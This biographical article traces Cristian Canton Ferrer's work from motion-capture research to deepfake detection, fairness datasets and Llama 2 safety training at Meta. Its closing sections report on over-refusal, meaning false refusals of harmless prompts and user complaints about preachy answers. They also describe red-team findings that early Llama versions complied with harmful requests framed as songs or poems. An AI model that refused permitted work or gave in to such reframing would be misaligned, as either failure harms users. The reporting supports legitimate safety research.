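# Cristian Canton Ferrer: from computer vision research to responsible AI at Meta and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center

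## Education and early research: Barcelona, Vicon and Microsoft

Cristian Canton Ferrer (born in Terrassa, near Barcelona, in 1980) is a researcher in computer vision, which uses computers to extract information from images and video. He received his doctorate in 2009, spent three years at the motion capture company Vicon and four at Microsoft Research, and joined Facebook in 2016 to work on harmful content and manipulated media. That work relies mainly on classifiers, trained models that assign an input to a category such as "allowed" or "banned". Deepfakes, which are images, video or audio altered or made with AI to show something that did not happen, are among the harder things to classify. In 2020 he set up an AI red team at Facebook, a group that looks for weaknesses in its own organisation's AI systems by acting as an attacker would. He led responsible AI at the company, now called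 Meta, from 2021, and in June 2025 the Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC), Spain's national supercomputing centre, named him associate director. The dates from 2016 on come from BSC's *BSC appoints Cristian Canton as associate director* (2025), and those for Vicon and Microsoft from a speaker biography at Pompeu Fabra University, *Canton Ferrer, Cristian*.

Canton took his master's degree and doctorate at the Technical University of Catalonia (UPC) in Barcelona, and wrote his master's thesis at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne. UPF gives the thesis's field as computer vision, but no title or year. Josep Ramon Casas and Montse Pardàs supervised his doctorate. Their image processing group took part in a European project on "smart rooms", which track the people inside them with cameras and microphones, and much of his early work came out of that project. His web page,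 *Cristian Canton*, lists papers from those years on estimating which way a person's head is turned, recognising sounds with the help of video, and an avatar that dances to music.

### From camera images to a body

Motion capture records a body's movements as the changing positions and angles of its joints. Film studios usually do this with markers on the actor's body and expensive dedicated cameras. In *Human Motion Capture with Scalable Body Models*, Canton Ferrer (2009) mostly tried to capture motion without markers and from bad data. He criticized earlier work for assuming clean input. In a real room, a table hides someone's legs or the software labels an arm as background, and a method built for complete bodies then goes wrong.

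Several synchronised cameras record a person from around a room, and the software separates the person from the background in each image. It also divides the room into small cubes, called voxels, as little as 2 cm on a side, and projects the centre of each cube into every camera's image. If the point lands on the person in all the views (with some tolerance for errors), the cube counts as occupied. The occupied cubes form a rough 3D model of the person. The software then gives each cube on the model's surface the average colour seen by the cameras with a clear view of it.

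Most competing systems analysed each camera's picture separately and merged the findings afterwards. Merging the raw data first avoids many problems with perspective and with objects blocking one another, but it takes a lot of computation, since halving the side of the cubes gives eight times as many. Colour was worth the extra computation in the stage that locates people in the room and tells them apart. That stage also gives the later ones a starting position, so nobody has to strike an agreed pose. Canton Ferrer dropped colour for the pose itself because his subjects often dressed in a single colour, so it added little.

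The thesis then uses an articulated body model, a skeleton that branches out from the pelvis. The model describes a pose with 27 numbers, 21 for joint angles and six for the position and orientation of the whole body. It keeps the joints within anatomical limits and estimates limb lengths from the person's height, using proportions from measurements of 25 people. According to the thesis, the height-based estimate may fail for anyone shorter than 160 cm or taller than 190 cm.

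To test a candidate pose, the program models the skeleton's limbs as cones, places them among the voxels, and measures how much of each limb lies in occupied space and how close its surface is to the reconstructed surface. The score drops if limbs overlap or extend outside the room. Scoring each limb separately worked better than scoring the body as a whole, because one completely misplaced arm can produce the same overall score as small errors in every limb.

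### Searching for the pose

That leaves the search for the 27 numbers that fit best, frame after frame. Canton Ferrer used the standard Bayesian scheme of prediction and update. Write yₜ for the pose at frame t, zₜ for the voxel data of that frame, and z₁:ₜ for all the data so far. Then

p(yₜ | z₁:ₜ) = κ · p(zₜ | yₜ) · ∫ p(yₜ | yₜ₋₁) · p(yₜ₋₁ | z₁:ₜ₋₁) dyₜ₋₁

The equation is easiest to read from right to left. The last factor is the belief about the pose one frame ago. The integral predicts the current pose by spreading that belief over the movements the person could have made since. Multiplying by the likelihood, p(zₜ | yₜ), updates the prediction by giving more weight to poses that explain the new data well. The constant κ only rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to one.

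Several quite different poses can fit the same data (the left and right ankles swapped, for instance), so the belief has several separate peaks. The Kalman filter, a classical method, can't solve this exactly because it assumes that movements are linear and all the uncertainty follows a bell curve. Checking every possible pose is also impractical, since a grid with only ten values for each of the 27 numbers would have 10²⁷ points. A particle filter is a tracking method that instead keeps many weighted guesses about a hidden state, in this case complete poses, and updates them with each new observation. At every frame, it copies the good guesses and discards the poor ones, nudges each copy at random within the joint limits, weights it by how well it fits the new data, and outputs the weighted average.

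The number of guesses an ordinary particle filter needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The thesis addresses this with annealing, which is named after the slow cooling of metal and which Deutscher and colleagues had already applied to motion tracking. Within each frame, the filter runs several rounds, and in the early rounds it raises the weights to a small power, which reduces the differences between them.

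For example, if two guesses have likelihoods of 0.9 and 0.1, raising them to the power 0.5 gives roughly 0.95 and 0.32, which rescale to weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A filter that draws 100 new guesses in proportion to weight would make about 25 copies of the weaker guess instead of 10. The weaker guess is therefore kept longer, which is useful if it lies near the true pose and the stronger one sits on a false peak. Later rounds use higher powers, so the guesses concentrate around the best peak.

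Canton Ferrer set the powers so that about half the guesses would survive each round. He also found that past a certain number of rounds, the guesses crowd so tightly around one peak that they no longer represent the alternatives, and tracking gets worse. He called this over-annealing and wrote that nobody had reported it before.

### A coarse body first, then a finer one

The thesis's main contribution applies the same idea to the body instead of the score. The search begins with a model of just the trunk, which needs six numbers for position and orientation. When that fits, a second model adds the neck and the main directions of the arms and legs, for a total of 16 numbers. A third adds the elbows, the knees and the remaining twists of the shoulders and hips. The thesis says this last model has 22 numbers, although the variables it lists add up to 24. Each stage starts from guesses that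 the previous one has improved, so the program does little work on the bend of an elbow before it has a good estimate of where the shoulder is.

The filter has to pass guesses from one model to the next. Pairing only the best guesses of the coarse model with the best of the finer one failed on fast movements, because it left out the weak guesses. The final version borrows from genetic algorithms and also pairs some strong guesses with weak ones. The finest model's answer then becomes the simpler models' starting point for the next frame.

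Limbs that the data do not show at all needed a different method. The program keeps a list of the limbs currently in the model, which always includes the trunk. It drops an arm, for example, when the guesses for it scatter by more than 15 degrees at all its joints and less than 5% of the arm's average position lies in occupied voxels. This prevents the missing data from pulling the rest of the body into a false pose. The program keeps searching the region where the arm should be, using a separate set of guesses, and restores the arm when the scatter falls below 5 degrees and the occupied share rises above 70%. These stricter conditions stop limbs from flickering in and out of the model.

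The evidence for this second method is weak. Canton Ferrer chose the thresholds by hand, and his usual measures did not allow a direct comparison because the number of limbs in the model keeps changing. Instead, he compared the results visually, using the example of a woman passing near a table that hides her legs. His method removed the legs and later an arm from the model, then restored them when the data improved, while the ordinary annealed filter produced contorted poses and eventually lost track of her. This example shows that the idea can work, but not how often it does.

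### Results on HumanEva-I

The thesis reports quantitative results for the coarse-to-fine method on HumanEva-I, a public set of recordings in which seven cameras film people moving while a professional Vicon system records the actual positions of their joints. The thesis used five actions (walking, jogging, gesturing, boxing, and throwing and catching) by three people, about ten minutes in total.

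The usual measure was the average distance between the estimated and true joint positions. Canton Ferrer objected that losing track of one hand can distort this average even when the rest of the body is right. So he also counted the share of joints estimated within 100 mm of their true positions, and averaged the error over those joints alone. He tested two versions of the coarse-to-fine method. Version 1 finds each limb's overall direction before bending it, and version 2 works out the limb progressively.

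| Method | Mean error, all joints (mm) | Joints within 100 mm (%) | Mean error of those joints (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annealed filter with markers | 59.88 | 95.32 | 45.85 |
| Annealed filter without markers | 121.18 | 71.36 | 90.17 |
| Coarse-to-fine, version 1 | 54.06 | 76.85 | 47.46 |
| Coarse-to-fine, version 2 | 51.34 | 76.42 | 45.31 |

Among the markerless methods, going from coarse to fine roughly halved the error on the joints that the filter found, but it found only about five more joints in every hundred. That gain looks larger under a stricter limit of 70 mm, where version 1 placed 71% of the joints correctly and the ordinary filter 55%. When both used 2,200 guesses per frame, version 1 found about 50% more joints than the ordinary filter. Version 1 did better on walking and jogging, where the limbs stay fairly straight, and version 2 on boxing, gesturing and throwing. The methods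 were still far too slow for live use. At the finest resolution, the ordinary markerless filter took more than six seconds per frame, although Canton Ferrer had not tuned it for speed.

Canton Ferrer simulated the data for the row with markers because the released images did not show the markers clearly. He projected the true joint positions into each camera's view, deleted some, and added false detections and noise. He conceded that he had perhaps made the conditions unrealistically hard. The near tie at about 45 mm therefore does not mean that his markerless method was as accurate as tracking with real markers.

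There is also a problem with the first column. If 23% of the joints are more than 100 mm off and the others average 47 mm, the mean over all joints cannot be below about 60 mm, yet the thesis gives 54 for version 1. Version 2 has the same difficulty. He may have computed the two measures on different bases, but he does not explain it. (Elsewhere two of the tables swap the ordinary filter's errors for boxing and for throwing, which suggests some haste.)

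He used the mean error to compare his results with those of other researchers. For walking, he reported 42 and 43 mm for his two versions, against about 100 mm for particle filters by Husz and colleagues and by Brubaker and colleagues. Urtasun and colleagues had 32.7 mm. The comparison is loose because the others reported different selections of actions and some used a different, smaller set of recordings.

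Urtasun's group used a method that learned from examples how images correspond to poses, which was not body tracking in Canton Ferrer's sense. He acknowledged that such methods were more accurate but argued that they could handle only the kinds of movement in their training data. That objection was reasonable in 2009, but his own 2016 papers all rely on models that learn from examples.

### Vicon, 2009 to 2012

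From the university he went to Vicon in Oxford, where, according to UPF, he applied computer vision to visual effects for film. The firm was already a presence in his thesis. Its equipment had supplied the true joint positions in HumanEva-I, and he had presented his marker-based method as a cheap alternative to professional systems of that kind. (He had tried it out on salsa, belly dancing and two Turkish folk dances, with six cameras and little yellow balls for markers.)

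It is hard to establish what he did at Vicon. Neither UPF nor the Barcelona Supercomputing Center names a film, product or colleague. Three of his journal papers are dated 2011, including one on scalable body models, but *Cristian Canton*, his page at GPI, his former research group in Barcelona, lists them among his contributions to that group. The closest thing to a published record of his time at Vicon is a 2012 book chapter with P. Smyth that surveys marker-based motion capture.

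### Microsoft Research, 2012 to 2016

Canton's first years at Microsoft are even less well documented. He lists no publications between that chapter and three papers from 2016. UPF says he worked at Microsoft Research in both Redmond, near Seattle, and Cambridge, England, but not when he was at each. GPI lists a 2015 talk by him titled "From Catalonia to America", which suggests that he had moved to America by then, and in 2016 he published under a Redmond address. There is nothing in these accounts about what, if anything, he built for Microsoft's products.

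*Learning by tracking* (2016), by Laura Leal-Taixé, Canton Ferrer and Konrad Schindler, returned to the problem of following people through video. It dealt with deciding whether a person in one frame is the same as a person in another, a basic step in tracking a crowd. According to a later review, *Multi-target tracking for video surveillance using deep affinity network* (2021), they trained a neural network on pairs of image patches to measure how alike the two are, combined its output with information about motion, and used an optimisation procedure to link the detections into paths. The network learned how to measure similarity, whereas Canton Ferrer had designed the measures in his thesis by hand.

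The other two papers dealt with emotion. *Emotion Recognition in the Wild from Videos using Images*, by Bargal, Emad Barsoum, Canton Ferrer and a fourth author, described an entry for a 2016 competition in recognising emotions from video clips. Canton Ferrer wrote the more interesting paper, *Training Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition with Crowd-Sourced Label Distribution* (2016), with Barsoum, Cha Zhang and Zhengyou Zhang. It addressed what to do when the people who label the training data disagree.

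A classifier for facial expressions learns from pictures that people have labelled "happy", "angry" and so on. Several people label each picture, and the traditional approach is to train on the majority label. If six people out of ten see fear in a face and four see surprise, the label is "fear", just as it would be if all ten had agreed. Barsoum, Canton Ferrer and their co-authors compared different ways of training a network on all the labels people gave each picture. They found that this gave higher accuracy than using only the majority label, and they released their data set, FER+.

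Treating disagreement as information makes sense because faces often express more than one thing and labellers disagree a lot. *AffectNet+* (2024), a later project on facial expressions, put the reported agreement between labellers at usually below 68%, and also gave each image several emotion labels with different degrees of confidence. In both approaches, the labels record what onlookers see in a face, which may differ from what the person feels.

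## Content moderation, deepfake detection and the AI Red Team at Facebook

After working on facial expression classification at Microsoft, Canton moved to Facebook, where he worked on classifying users' posts. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center (BSC) says he was in the company's Community Integrity division from 2016. This is consistent with UPF's dates for his time at Microsoft, although both accounts may well come from Canton himself. He led the division's computer vision team, which also worked on misinformation, and BSC says he paid special attention to child safety and terrorism.

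Facebook had already automated part of this work. In 2015 it began using AI to flag images of nudity, illegal goods and other banned content for people to check, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* with its chief technology officer. By 2016 the AI was reporting more offensive photos than users were. Facebook's *Hard Questions* (2018) reports that the number of human reviewers also kept growing, from 7,500 in July 2018 to roughly twice that by December.

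### What the classifiers looked for

*Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) surveys techniques for finding banned posts. Its eight authors all worked at Facebook AI and drew on their experience there, but they warn that they are not describing Facebook's own methods. The survey is a fair guide to the kind of classifier Canton's team worked on, but not to how well the team's classifiers performed.

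For images, the main targets were nudity, pornography, graphic violence, gore, drugs and weapons. The simplest classifiers give the whole picture one label. Others find the regions that might contain a person or an object and classify each one, and the most detailed label every pixel. The survey includes photos of marijuana and fried broccoli that most people would struggle to tell apart but that, according to the survey, current systems could. Context is harder to judge, because a bloody body probably breaks the rules but a birth scene may not.

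In video, a violation may last only a few seconds in a long and otherwise harmless recording. The usual approach is to cut the video into short clips, analyse each one and combine the results, giving extra weight to the clips that stand out. For known images of child abuse, companies use digital fingerprints instead. A program such as PhotoDNA computes a fingerprint for each image, and companies exchange lists of fingerprints so that they don't have to share the images themselves.

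The platform may delete a flagged post at once if the classifier is very confident. Otherwise the post goes to human reviewers, and the platform may show it to fewer people while they decide. Factual claims go to outside fact-checkers. Halevy and colleagues wanted classifiers to flag too much rather than too little, because a missed post can do serious harm and reviewers can correct a false alarm. This only works if the reviewers can keep up with the false alarms, which becomes a problem with deepfakes.

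People who post banned material for money or politics change their methods when a platform catches them, so the amount of banned material can rise again just after a classifier has done well. Companies publish so little about their classifiers partly for this reason, and partly because some of the training data, such as images of child abuse, is illegal to share.

### Hateful memes

Canton also kept up his ties with UPC. *Hate Speech in Pixels* (Sabat, Canton Ferrer and Giro-i-Nieto, 2019) describes an attempt to detect hateful memes, in which a picture and caption that are harmless separately can be insulting together. The program extracted the caption with text recognition software, turned the words into 768 numbers with one pretrained network and the picture into 4,096 with another, and passed them all to a small classifier.

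The classifier that combined picture and text was right on 83.3% of memes it had not trained on. Using only the picture gave 83.0% and using only the text gave 76.1%. Labeling every meme harmless would have given 66%. The paper concludes that the picture matters much more than the words.

The data set weakens that conclusion. Sabat and colleagues took the 1,695 "hateful" memes from Google Images searches for racist memes and memes about Jews and Muslims, and the 3,325 "harmless" ones from a Reddit collection they assumed was free of hate. A classifier could therefore do well by recognising which website a picture came from. They noticed a similar problem themselves, as captions tended to be placed differently in the two groups. They also picked their best scores on the same 754 memes they reported results for. They called the problem far from solved, thought human moderators would still have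 to check many of the memes, and pointed out that someone could misuse the program to find especially hateful combinations of text and image.

### The AI Red Team

Facebook's AI Red Team took the role of an attacker. At the AI & Big Data Congress in Catalonia, Canton said that "we test and stress our own AI systems to stay ahead of external attackers", as Eurecat, the technology centre that coordinates the event, reported. According to his speaker biography for the RSA security conference, *Cristian Canton*, the team focused on weaknesses related to misinformation and election interference.

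The fullest account of the work is Canton Ferrer's slide deck *Abuses and misuses of AI*, from 2020 or later. He distinguishes abuses, in which someone makes an AI system fail, from misuses, in which the system works as intended but someone uses it to do harm. His example of an abuse is a small change to a picture of a panda that makes a classifier label it a gibbon. To illustrate misuse, he shows computer-generated faces that people used as profile pictures for fake accounts.

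A company can't deal with every possible attack, so Canton Ferrer ranks them by severity times likelihood. Severity includes harm to people, financial loss, leaked data and bad publicity. Likelihood depends on how easily someone could discover the attack, what it would cost and who would want to do it. The red team then had to convince the people in charge of a product that the worst case was worth preparing for.

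He also describes "risk-a-thons", which for deepfake detectors covered fakes made by unfamiliar methods, deliberate noise, make-up and hats, and faces with burns or vitiligo. According to the slides, a separate "blue team" was responsible for building defences. In practice the division can't have been that strict, because the duties of Stefan Hermanek, the red team's product manager, included improving the robustness of Facebook's moderation systems, according to RSA Conference's page on Hermanek.

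Hermanek also led the first "AI Red Table", a meeting of red teamers from companies and universities. Other members of the AI Red Team included research scientist Caner Hazirbas (Meta's *Caner Hazirbas*) and software engineer Joanna Bitton. InfoconDB's *Joanna Bitton* calls her an original member and credits her with AugLy, a library for altering images, text, audio and video in ways that can test classifiers.

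Facebook's AI Red Team already existed in 2019, although BSC says Canton Ferrer created "the industry's first AI Red Team" in 2020. *The Deepfake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Preview Dataset* (Dolhansky, Howes et al., 2019), from October 2019, lists "AI Red Team, Facebook AI" as the affiliation of its five authors, including Canton Ferrer. Mike Schroepfer, then chief technology officer, wrote on Facebook's technology site in 2020 that he had decided to create the DFDC at a meeting with the AI Red Team "last Spring". He must have meant the spring of 2019, because Facebook announced the contest that September.

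The claim to be first doesn't hold up either, at least as BSC words it. Microsoft says it set up its own AI Red Team in 2018. That statement, from 2023, is also a company's account of itself, but Microsoft repeated the year in 2025 and names the founder, Siva Kumar. A narrower claim might hold, because Microsoft's team began as a traditional group of cybersecurity experts, while Facebook's came out of computer vision and worked on misinformation. But BSC doesn't make that distinction.

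### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

At that meeting, Schroepfer complained that researchers kept improving deepfakes while hardly anyone worked on detecting them. The DFDC was meant to change that by offering a large free data set and $1 million in prizes. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the Partnership on AI (a non-profit coalition) and several universities joined. VentureBeat reported that Facebook contributed about $10 million and Amazon $1 million in computing credits.

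Most earlier data sets were small and used YouTube videos of people who had not agreed to have their faces swapped. Facebook paid actors who had agreed to it. The preview data set of October 2019 had a little over 5,200 clips, featuring 66 actors and two undisclosed methods of face swapping. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020), which Dolhansky, Bitton and Canton Ferrer wrote with Ben Pflaum, Jikuo Lu, Russ Howes and Menglin Wang, described the full version.

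For the full version, 3,426 actors recorded 38 days of video in ordinary rooms and outdoors, without professional lighting. Only 960 of them appear in the finished dataset, because the team ran out of time and computing power. The training set had 119,154 ten-second clips, of which about 100,000 were fake.

Most of the fakes came from the deepfake autoencoder, a type of program that was popular with amateurs. It has one encoder, which compresses a picture of a face into a short description, and two decoders, which each learn to rebuild one person's face from that description. Since the encoder handles pictures of both people, it learns what the pictures have in common, such as pose and lighting, while each decoder learns what its own person looks like. To swap the faces, the program encodes a frame of person A and gives the result to person B's decoder, which produces B's face with A's pose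 and lighting.

Each pair of people needs its own autoencoder and about a day of training. The team trained models for 6,683 pairs of people who looked alike, using more than 800 graphics processors. It also used a method that warps one face to fit another and three that rely on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another learns to tell them from real ones. The autoencoders gave the best results overall. The method based on StyleGAN often left the eyes looking in different directions.

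The contest opened in December 2019 and closed on March 31, 2020, according to Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020), though VentureBeat gives the closing date as May 31. The 2,114 participants (Dolhansky and colleagues call them teams) submitted 35,109 models. Contestants could track their progress on a public test of 4,000 clips, but the prizes depended on a black-box test of 10,000 clips, which contestants never saw. Half of the clips in each test were fake. The organizers altered most of the clips they had made themselves, for example by blurring them or adding dog-face filters.

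The organisers ranked the models by log loss. A detector gives each video i a probability pᵢ of being fake, and yᵢ is 1 if the video really is fake and 0 if it is real. For n videos,

log loss = −(1/n) · Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Lower scores are better. A detector that answers 50% for every video scores 0.69, and about 40% of the final scores were worse than that. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily, so a detector that gives a real video a 99% chance of being fake scores 4.6 on that video.

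### Why the scores fell

The best model on the public test was 82.56% accurate. The best on the black-box test, by Selim Seferbekov, an engineer in Belarus, was 65.18% accurate. Because these were different models, the gap doesn't show how much any one model's accuracy fell between the tests. Seferbekov had ranked fourth on the public test, and the eventual runner-up had ranked 37th.

The main difference between the tests is that half of the black-box clips came from the internet. Dolhansky and colleagues give the log loss for each half:

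| Entrant | All clips | Facebook's own clips | Internet clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.428 | 0.198 | 0.661 |
| WM | 0.428 | 0.179 | 0.681 |
| NtechLab | 0.435 | 0.170 | 0.704 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.435 | 0.188 | 0.683 |
| The Medics | 0.437 | 0.216 | 0.662 |

Facebook's own clips included unfamiliar people and novelty filters, and the winners did well on those clips, so neither was evidently the main problem. On the internet clips, the winners scored close to 0.69, and NtechLab scored worse.

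These numbers also put limits on Seferbekov's accuracy. Every wrong answer adds at least 0.69 to the total, so an average of 0.198 means he was wrong on at most 29% of Facebook's own clips. If he was right on at least 71% of those and 65% overall, he can't have been right on more than about 59% of the internet clips. (This assumes that Meta counted a video as fake when the model gave it more than a 50% chance.)

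Nobody has established exactly what made the internet clips so hard. Kahn (2020), in *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes*, suggested that the cause was subtle differences between Facebook's fakes and genuine deepfakes. The organisers had also deliberately included awkward cases, such as make-up tutorials and paintings.

Some of what the detectors had learned did help on the internet clips, though. Dolhansky and colleagues also report the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real video. Guessing gets 0.5, and the best models got 0.734 on the internet clips. Models that did well on one kind of clip also tended to do well on the other, and they took both results as evidence that training on their data helps with real deepfakes. The AUC is decent evidence for a modest effect, but the correlation is weaker evidence because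 many entries were no better than random and would do badly on both kinds of clip anyway.

### A million videos

Half of the test videos were fake, but very few videos on a social network are. If a million videos included 1,000 fakes, a detector that was right 65% of the time on both real and fake videos would flag 650 fakes and 349,650 real videos, so about one in 539 flagged videos would be fake. Even a detector that was right 99% of the time would flag 9,990 real videos along with 990 fakes.

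Canton Ferrer's team knew this. Both data set papers propose a weighted precision,

wP = TP / (TP + α · FP)

where TP is the number of fakes caught and FP the number of real videos flagged. The factor α corrects for how much rarer fakes are on the platform than in the test. On 1,000 fakes and 1,000 real videos, the 65% detector has 650 true positives and 350 false ones. With α = 999, the formula gives the same one in 539. The team thought that fewer than one video in a million might be a deepfake, which would make things far worse. It still ranked the contestants by log loss, because the weighted precision came out tiny and jumped around too much.

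A detector raises fewer false alarms if it flags only the videos it scores as most likely to be fake. When Seferbekov's model was set to catch 10% of the fakes among the internet clips, 98% of the clips it flagged were fake. At the same error rates, it would find 100 fakes in the hypothetical million videos and flag about 2,000 real ones, which reviewers could handle, but that estimate rests on only about five false alarms in the test. When the model was set to catch 90% of the fakes, 54% of the clips it flagged were fake, hardly better than flagging everything.

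### Criticism and reply

Biometric Update's *Some surprising questions, fewer insights after Deepfake Detection Challenge* found "few if any unique or actionable insights" in the results. The publication complained that nobody knew why models that did well in public tests failed in private ones, or why the winners had ignored standard forensic methods, such as looking for traces that a camera leaves in an image. Meta said such methods either didn't work for this task or weren't widely used by the contestants, which leaves the question open.

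Schroepfer defended the contest when the results came out, telling reporters that nine months earlier nobody could simply download a good deepfake detector, and that a baseline that works reasonably well gives people a starting point. He also said accuracy had risen from about 50% in the first entries to 82%, though the latter is the more favorable figure, from the public test. He argued to Kahn that even an imperfect detector could deter unskilled forgers and save reviewers some work. Facebook planned to borrow ideas from the winning model without using the same code, partly because attackers could study that code.

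The contest didn't produce a reliable detector, as critics said, and Meta itself called the problem unsolved. But the black-box test showed how misleading a score on home-made data can be, and Canton Ferrer used it in his slides to make that point. The data and the winners' code stayed useful to other researchers, and Meta later compared the winning detectors across skin tones.

### Deepfake detection since the contest

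Detectors still have the same weakness. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested them on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that circulated in 2024, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Compared with older benchmarks, the AUC of the best open-source detectors fell by 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images. Since guessing scores 0.5, a nearly perfect detector that loses half its AUC is no better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better but didn't match human forensic analysts, and none reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

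Newer detectors often score very well in published tests. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) lists one with an AUC of around 99% on controlled data sets but 80 to 81% on WildDeepfake, which was collected from the internet. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites research that attributes this kind of gap to shortcuts, meaning that a detector gets a high score by learning some quirk of the benchmark without learning much about forgery.

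Social networks make deepfakes harder to detect by compressing a video each time someone reposts it, which removes many of the faint traces that detectors look for. *Reality Perception Gap* (November 2026), a benchmark of 10,000 real and fake videos, imitates this compression and tests 18 modern detectors. Seven of them use models that handle both images and language, and most of these classify nearly every video as real. That keeps false alarms down, but a platform that relied on them would miss most of the fakes.

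## Responsible AI at Meta: fairness data and the safety of Llama

In April 2021, Canton Ferrer and five colleagues published Casual Conversations, a collection of videos they used to check whether the winning DFDC detectors worked equally well on everybody. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (Hazirbas, Bitton and colleagues, 2021) describes the collection. Canton Ferrer is the paper's last author, and four of his co-authors were current or former members of the AI Red Team.

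### Casual Conversations

The collection has 45,186 videos, each about a minute long, of 3,011 people chatting in five American cities. They were paid actors who had agreed to the use of their likeness. They also stated their own age and gender, whereas most public data sets relied on guesses by other people or software.

Eight outside raters judged each actor's skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale, which classifies skin by its reaction to ultraviolet light, from type I (pale, always burns) to type VI (very dark, never burns). Unsure votes counted half, and each actor was assigned the type with the highest total. Hazirbas and colleagues preferred this to labelling ethnicity, which they thought too subjective to judge by eye. They admitted that the scale is crude, since three of its six types cover white skin and only one covers black skin.

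Facebook had used some of the same recordings in the DFDC's black-box test. The team could therefore match 4,945 test clips to the new labels and score the five winners separately for each group. These are their log losses for four of the six skin types (lower is better):

| Entrant | All clips | Type I | Type III | Type V | Type VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selim Seferbekov | 0.195 | 0.147 | 0.173 | 0.208 | 0.265 |
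| WM | 0.176 | 0.110 | 0.175 | 0.183 | 0.202 |
| NtechLab | 0.166 | 0.142 | 0.165 | 0.176 | 0.209 |
| Eighteen Years Old | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.204 | 0.177 | 0.209 |
| The Medics | 0.213 | 0.164 | 0.226 | 0.202 | 0.219 |

Every detector did worse on the darkest skin than on the palest, by between 34% (The Medics) and 84% (WM). Hazirbas and colleagues concluded that all five had a large bias towards lighter skin. That slightly oversimplifies the results, because the loss doesn't rise steadily as skin types get darker. Two of the detectors did better on type V than on type III, and all five did better on type IV than on types II and III.

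The false alarms are more worrying, because a platform that used these detectors would probably suspect honest users with dark skin more often than others. Depending on the detector, 42% to 50% of the real videos wrongly called fake showed people with skin of type V or VI, who make up about a third of the people in the collection. The comparison is approximate, because the 4,945 clips may have a different mix of skin types.

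Four of the five detectors did slightly better on the dimly lit videos, so poor lighting is not an obvious explanation. The team suspected that the training data had too few people from some groups. The contestants had no labels for skin tone, so they couldn't easily have checked.

Hazirbas and colleagues found a larger gap in three published programs that predict a person's gender from their face. The best of them, LightFace, had a precision of 56 to 62% for skin types I to IV but 42% for types V and VI.

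The licence lets people use the labels to test models but not to train them. Researchers later added transcripts, described in *Towards Measuring Fairness in Speech Recognition* (2021), so that the videos could also be used to test speech recognition.

### Canton's post

Canton moved into responsible AI later in 2021, in November according to his profile on The Org, which publishes company organisation charts. Meta used the term "responsible AI" for its work on the fairness, robustness, safety, transparency and governance of AI. The team had existed since 2019, according to Startup Daily.

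Canton's exact rank at Meta is unclear. BSC calls him both "head" and "director" of responsible AI in the same announcement, while NPR called him head of engineering for responsible AI in 2023. That January, Esteban Arcaute signed a progress report by Meta (2023) as "Director, Responsible AI". Rachad Alao had led Facebook's responsible AI effort before a spell at Google, according to AI Council's *Rachad Alao*. "Head of engineering" is probably the most precise title for Canton's job in 2023, and many others share credit for the organisation's work.

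As part of a settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta built a system to make the delivery of housing ads fairer. Even if an advertiser doesn't target by race or sex, the ad auction can show the ad mostly to one group. The system regularly compares the people who have seen an ad with the wider audience the advertiser selected. If the two differ too much in age, gender or estimated race, it adjusts who sees the ad next. It works only with totals for each group and never receives an individual's estimated race.

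Meta also wanted to know whether Instagram treated people of different races differently, which is hard to measure without collecting data on race. It surveyed users willing to state their race and split the encrypted answers among several outside partners. The partners could calculate totals together, but neither Meta nor any single partner could read an individual's answer. Meta credits these projects to a team that included engineers, lawyers and civil rights specialists, and doesn't single out Canton.

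### Safety training for Llama 2

Canton's part in Llama, Meta's family of language models with downloadable weights, is better documented. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists him as a contributor, a rank below core contributor, and as one of 21 organisers of the internal red team, along with Joanna Bitton.

The training began with people writing prompts that might make the model give unsafe answers. Each prompt combined a risk, such as terrorism or bad medical advice, with a style of attack, such as role play or deliberate misspelling. The same people then wrote a safe answer to each prompt, and the model learned to imitate these answers. After a few thousand examples, the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the ones people wrote, so Meta changed the method.

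From then on, people compared several of the model's answers to a risky prompt and picked the safest. Meta used those choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would consider safer. Meta then trained the chat model on risky prompts, adjusting it towards answers with high scores. A separate reward model scored helpfulness.

In a third technique, Meta put a sentence such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of a risky prompt, which tends to produce a more careful answer. Meta then trained the model to give that answer without the sentence. The technique sometimes made good answers vague and preachy, so Meta kept the new answer only when the safety reward model scored it higher than the original.

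A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so Touvron and colleagues tested whether adding safety data made the model less helpful. They trained six versions on the same roughly 900,000 helpfulness examples, varying the amount of safety data from none to about 100,000 examples. Safety scores rose as safety data was added, while the average helpfulness score stayed flat. However, both scores came from Meta's own reward models, and the researchers noticed when talking to the models that the safer versions were more cautious.

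They therefore counted false refusals, in which a model turns down a harmless request for safety reasons. The rate on ordinary prompts was about 0.05%, even with all the safety data. It was much higher on 210 prompts they had picked for sounding dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet.

Zhong, in *‘Llama 2 went on a rampage about political correctness’*, collected complaints from Reddit that the model lectured people and refused reasonable requests. Some of the examples are weak. One was a refusal to list the ingredients of methamphetamine, though another was about thermite, which welders use. People post about refusals and not about the thousands of ordinary answers, so the complaints don't contradict Meta's 0.05% figure. But Meta's test prompts may have been tamer than what users asked.

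### Counting successful attacks

More than 350 people took part in the red teaming, including Meta employees, contractors and outside specialists in fields such as election fraud and civil rights. They found that early versions refused direct requests but complied when asked for the same content as a song or poem. Some versions labelled the content inappropriate but provided it anyway. One tester preferred to phrase requests in positive, "empowering" language.

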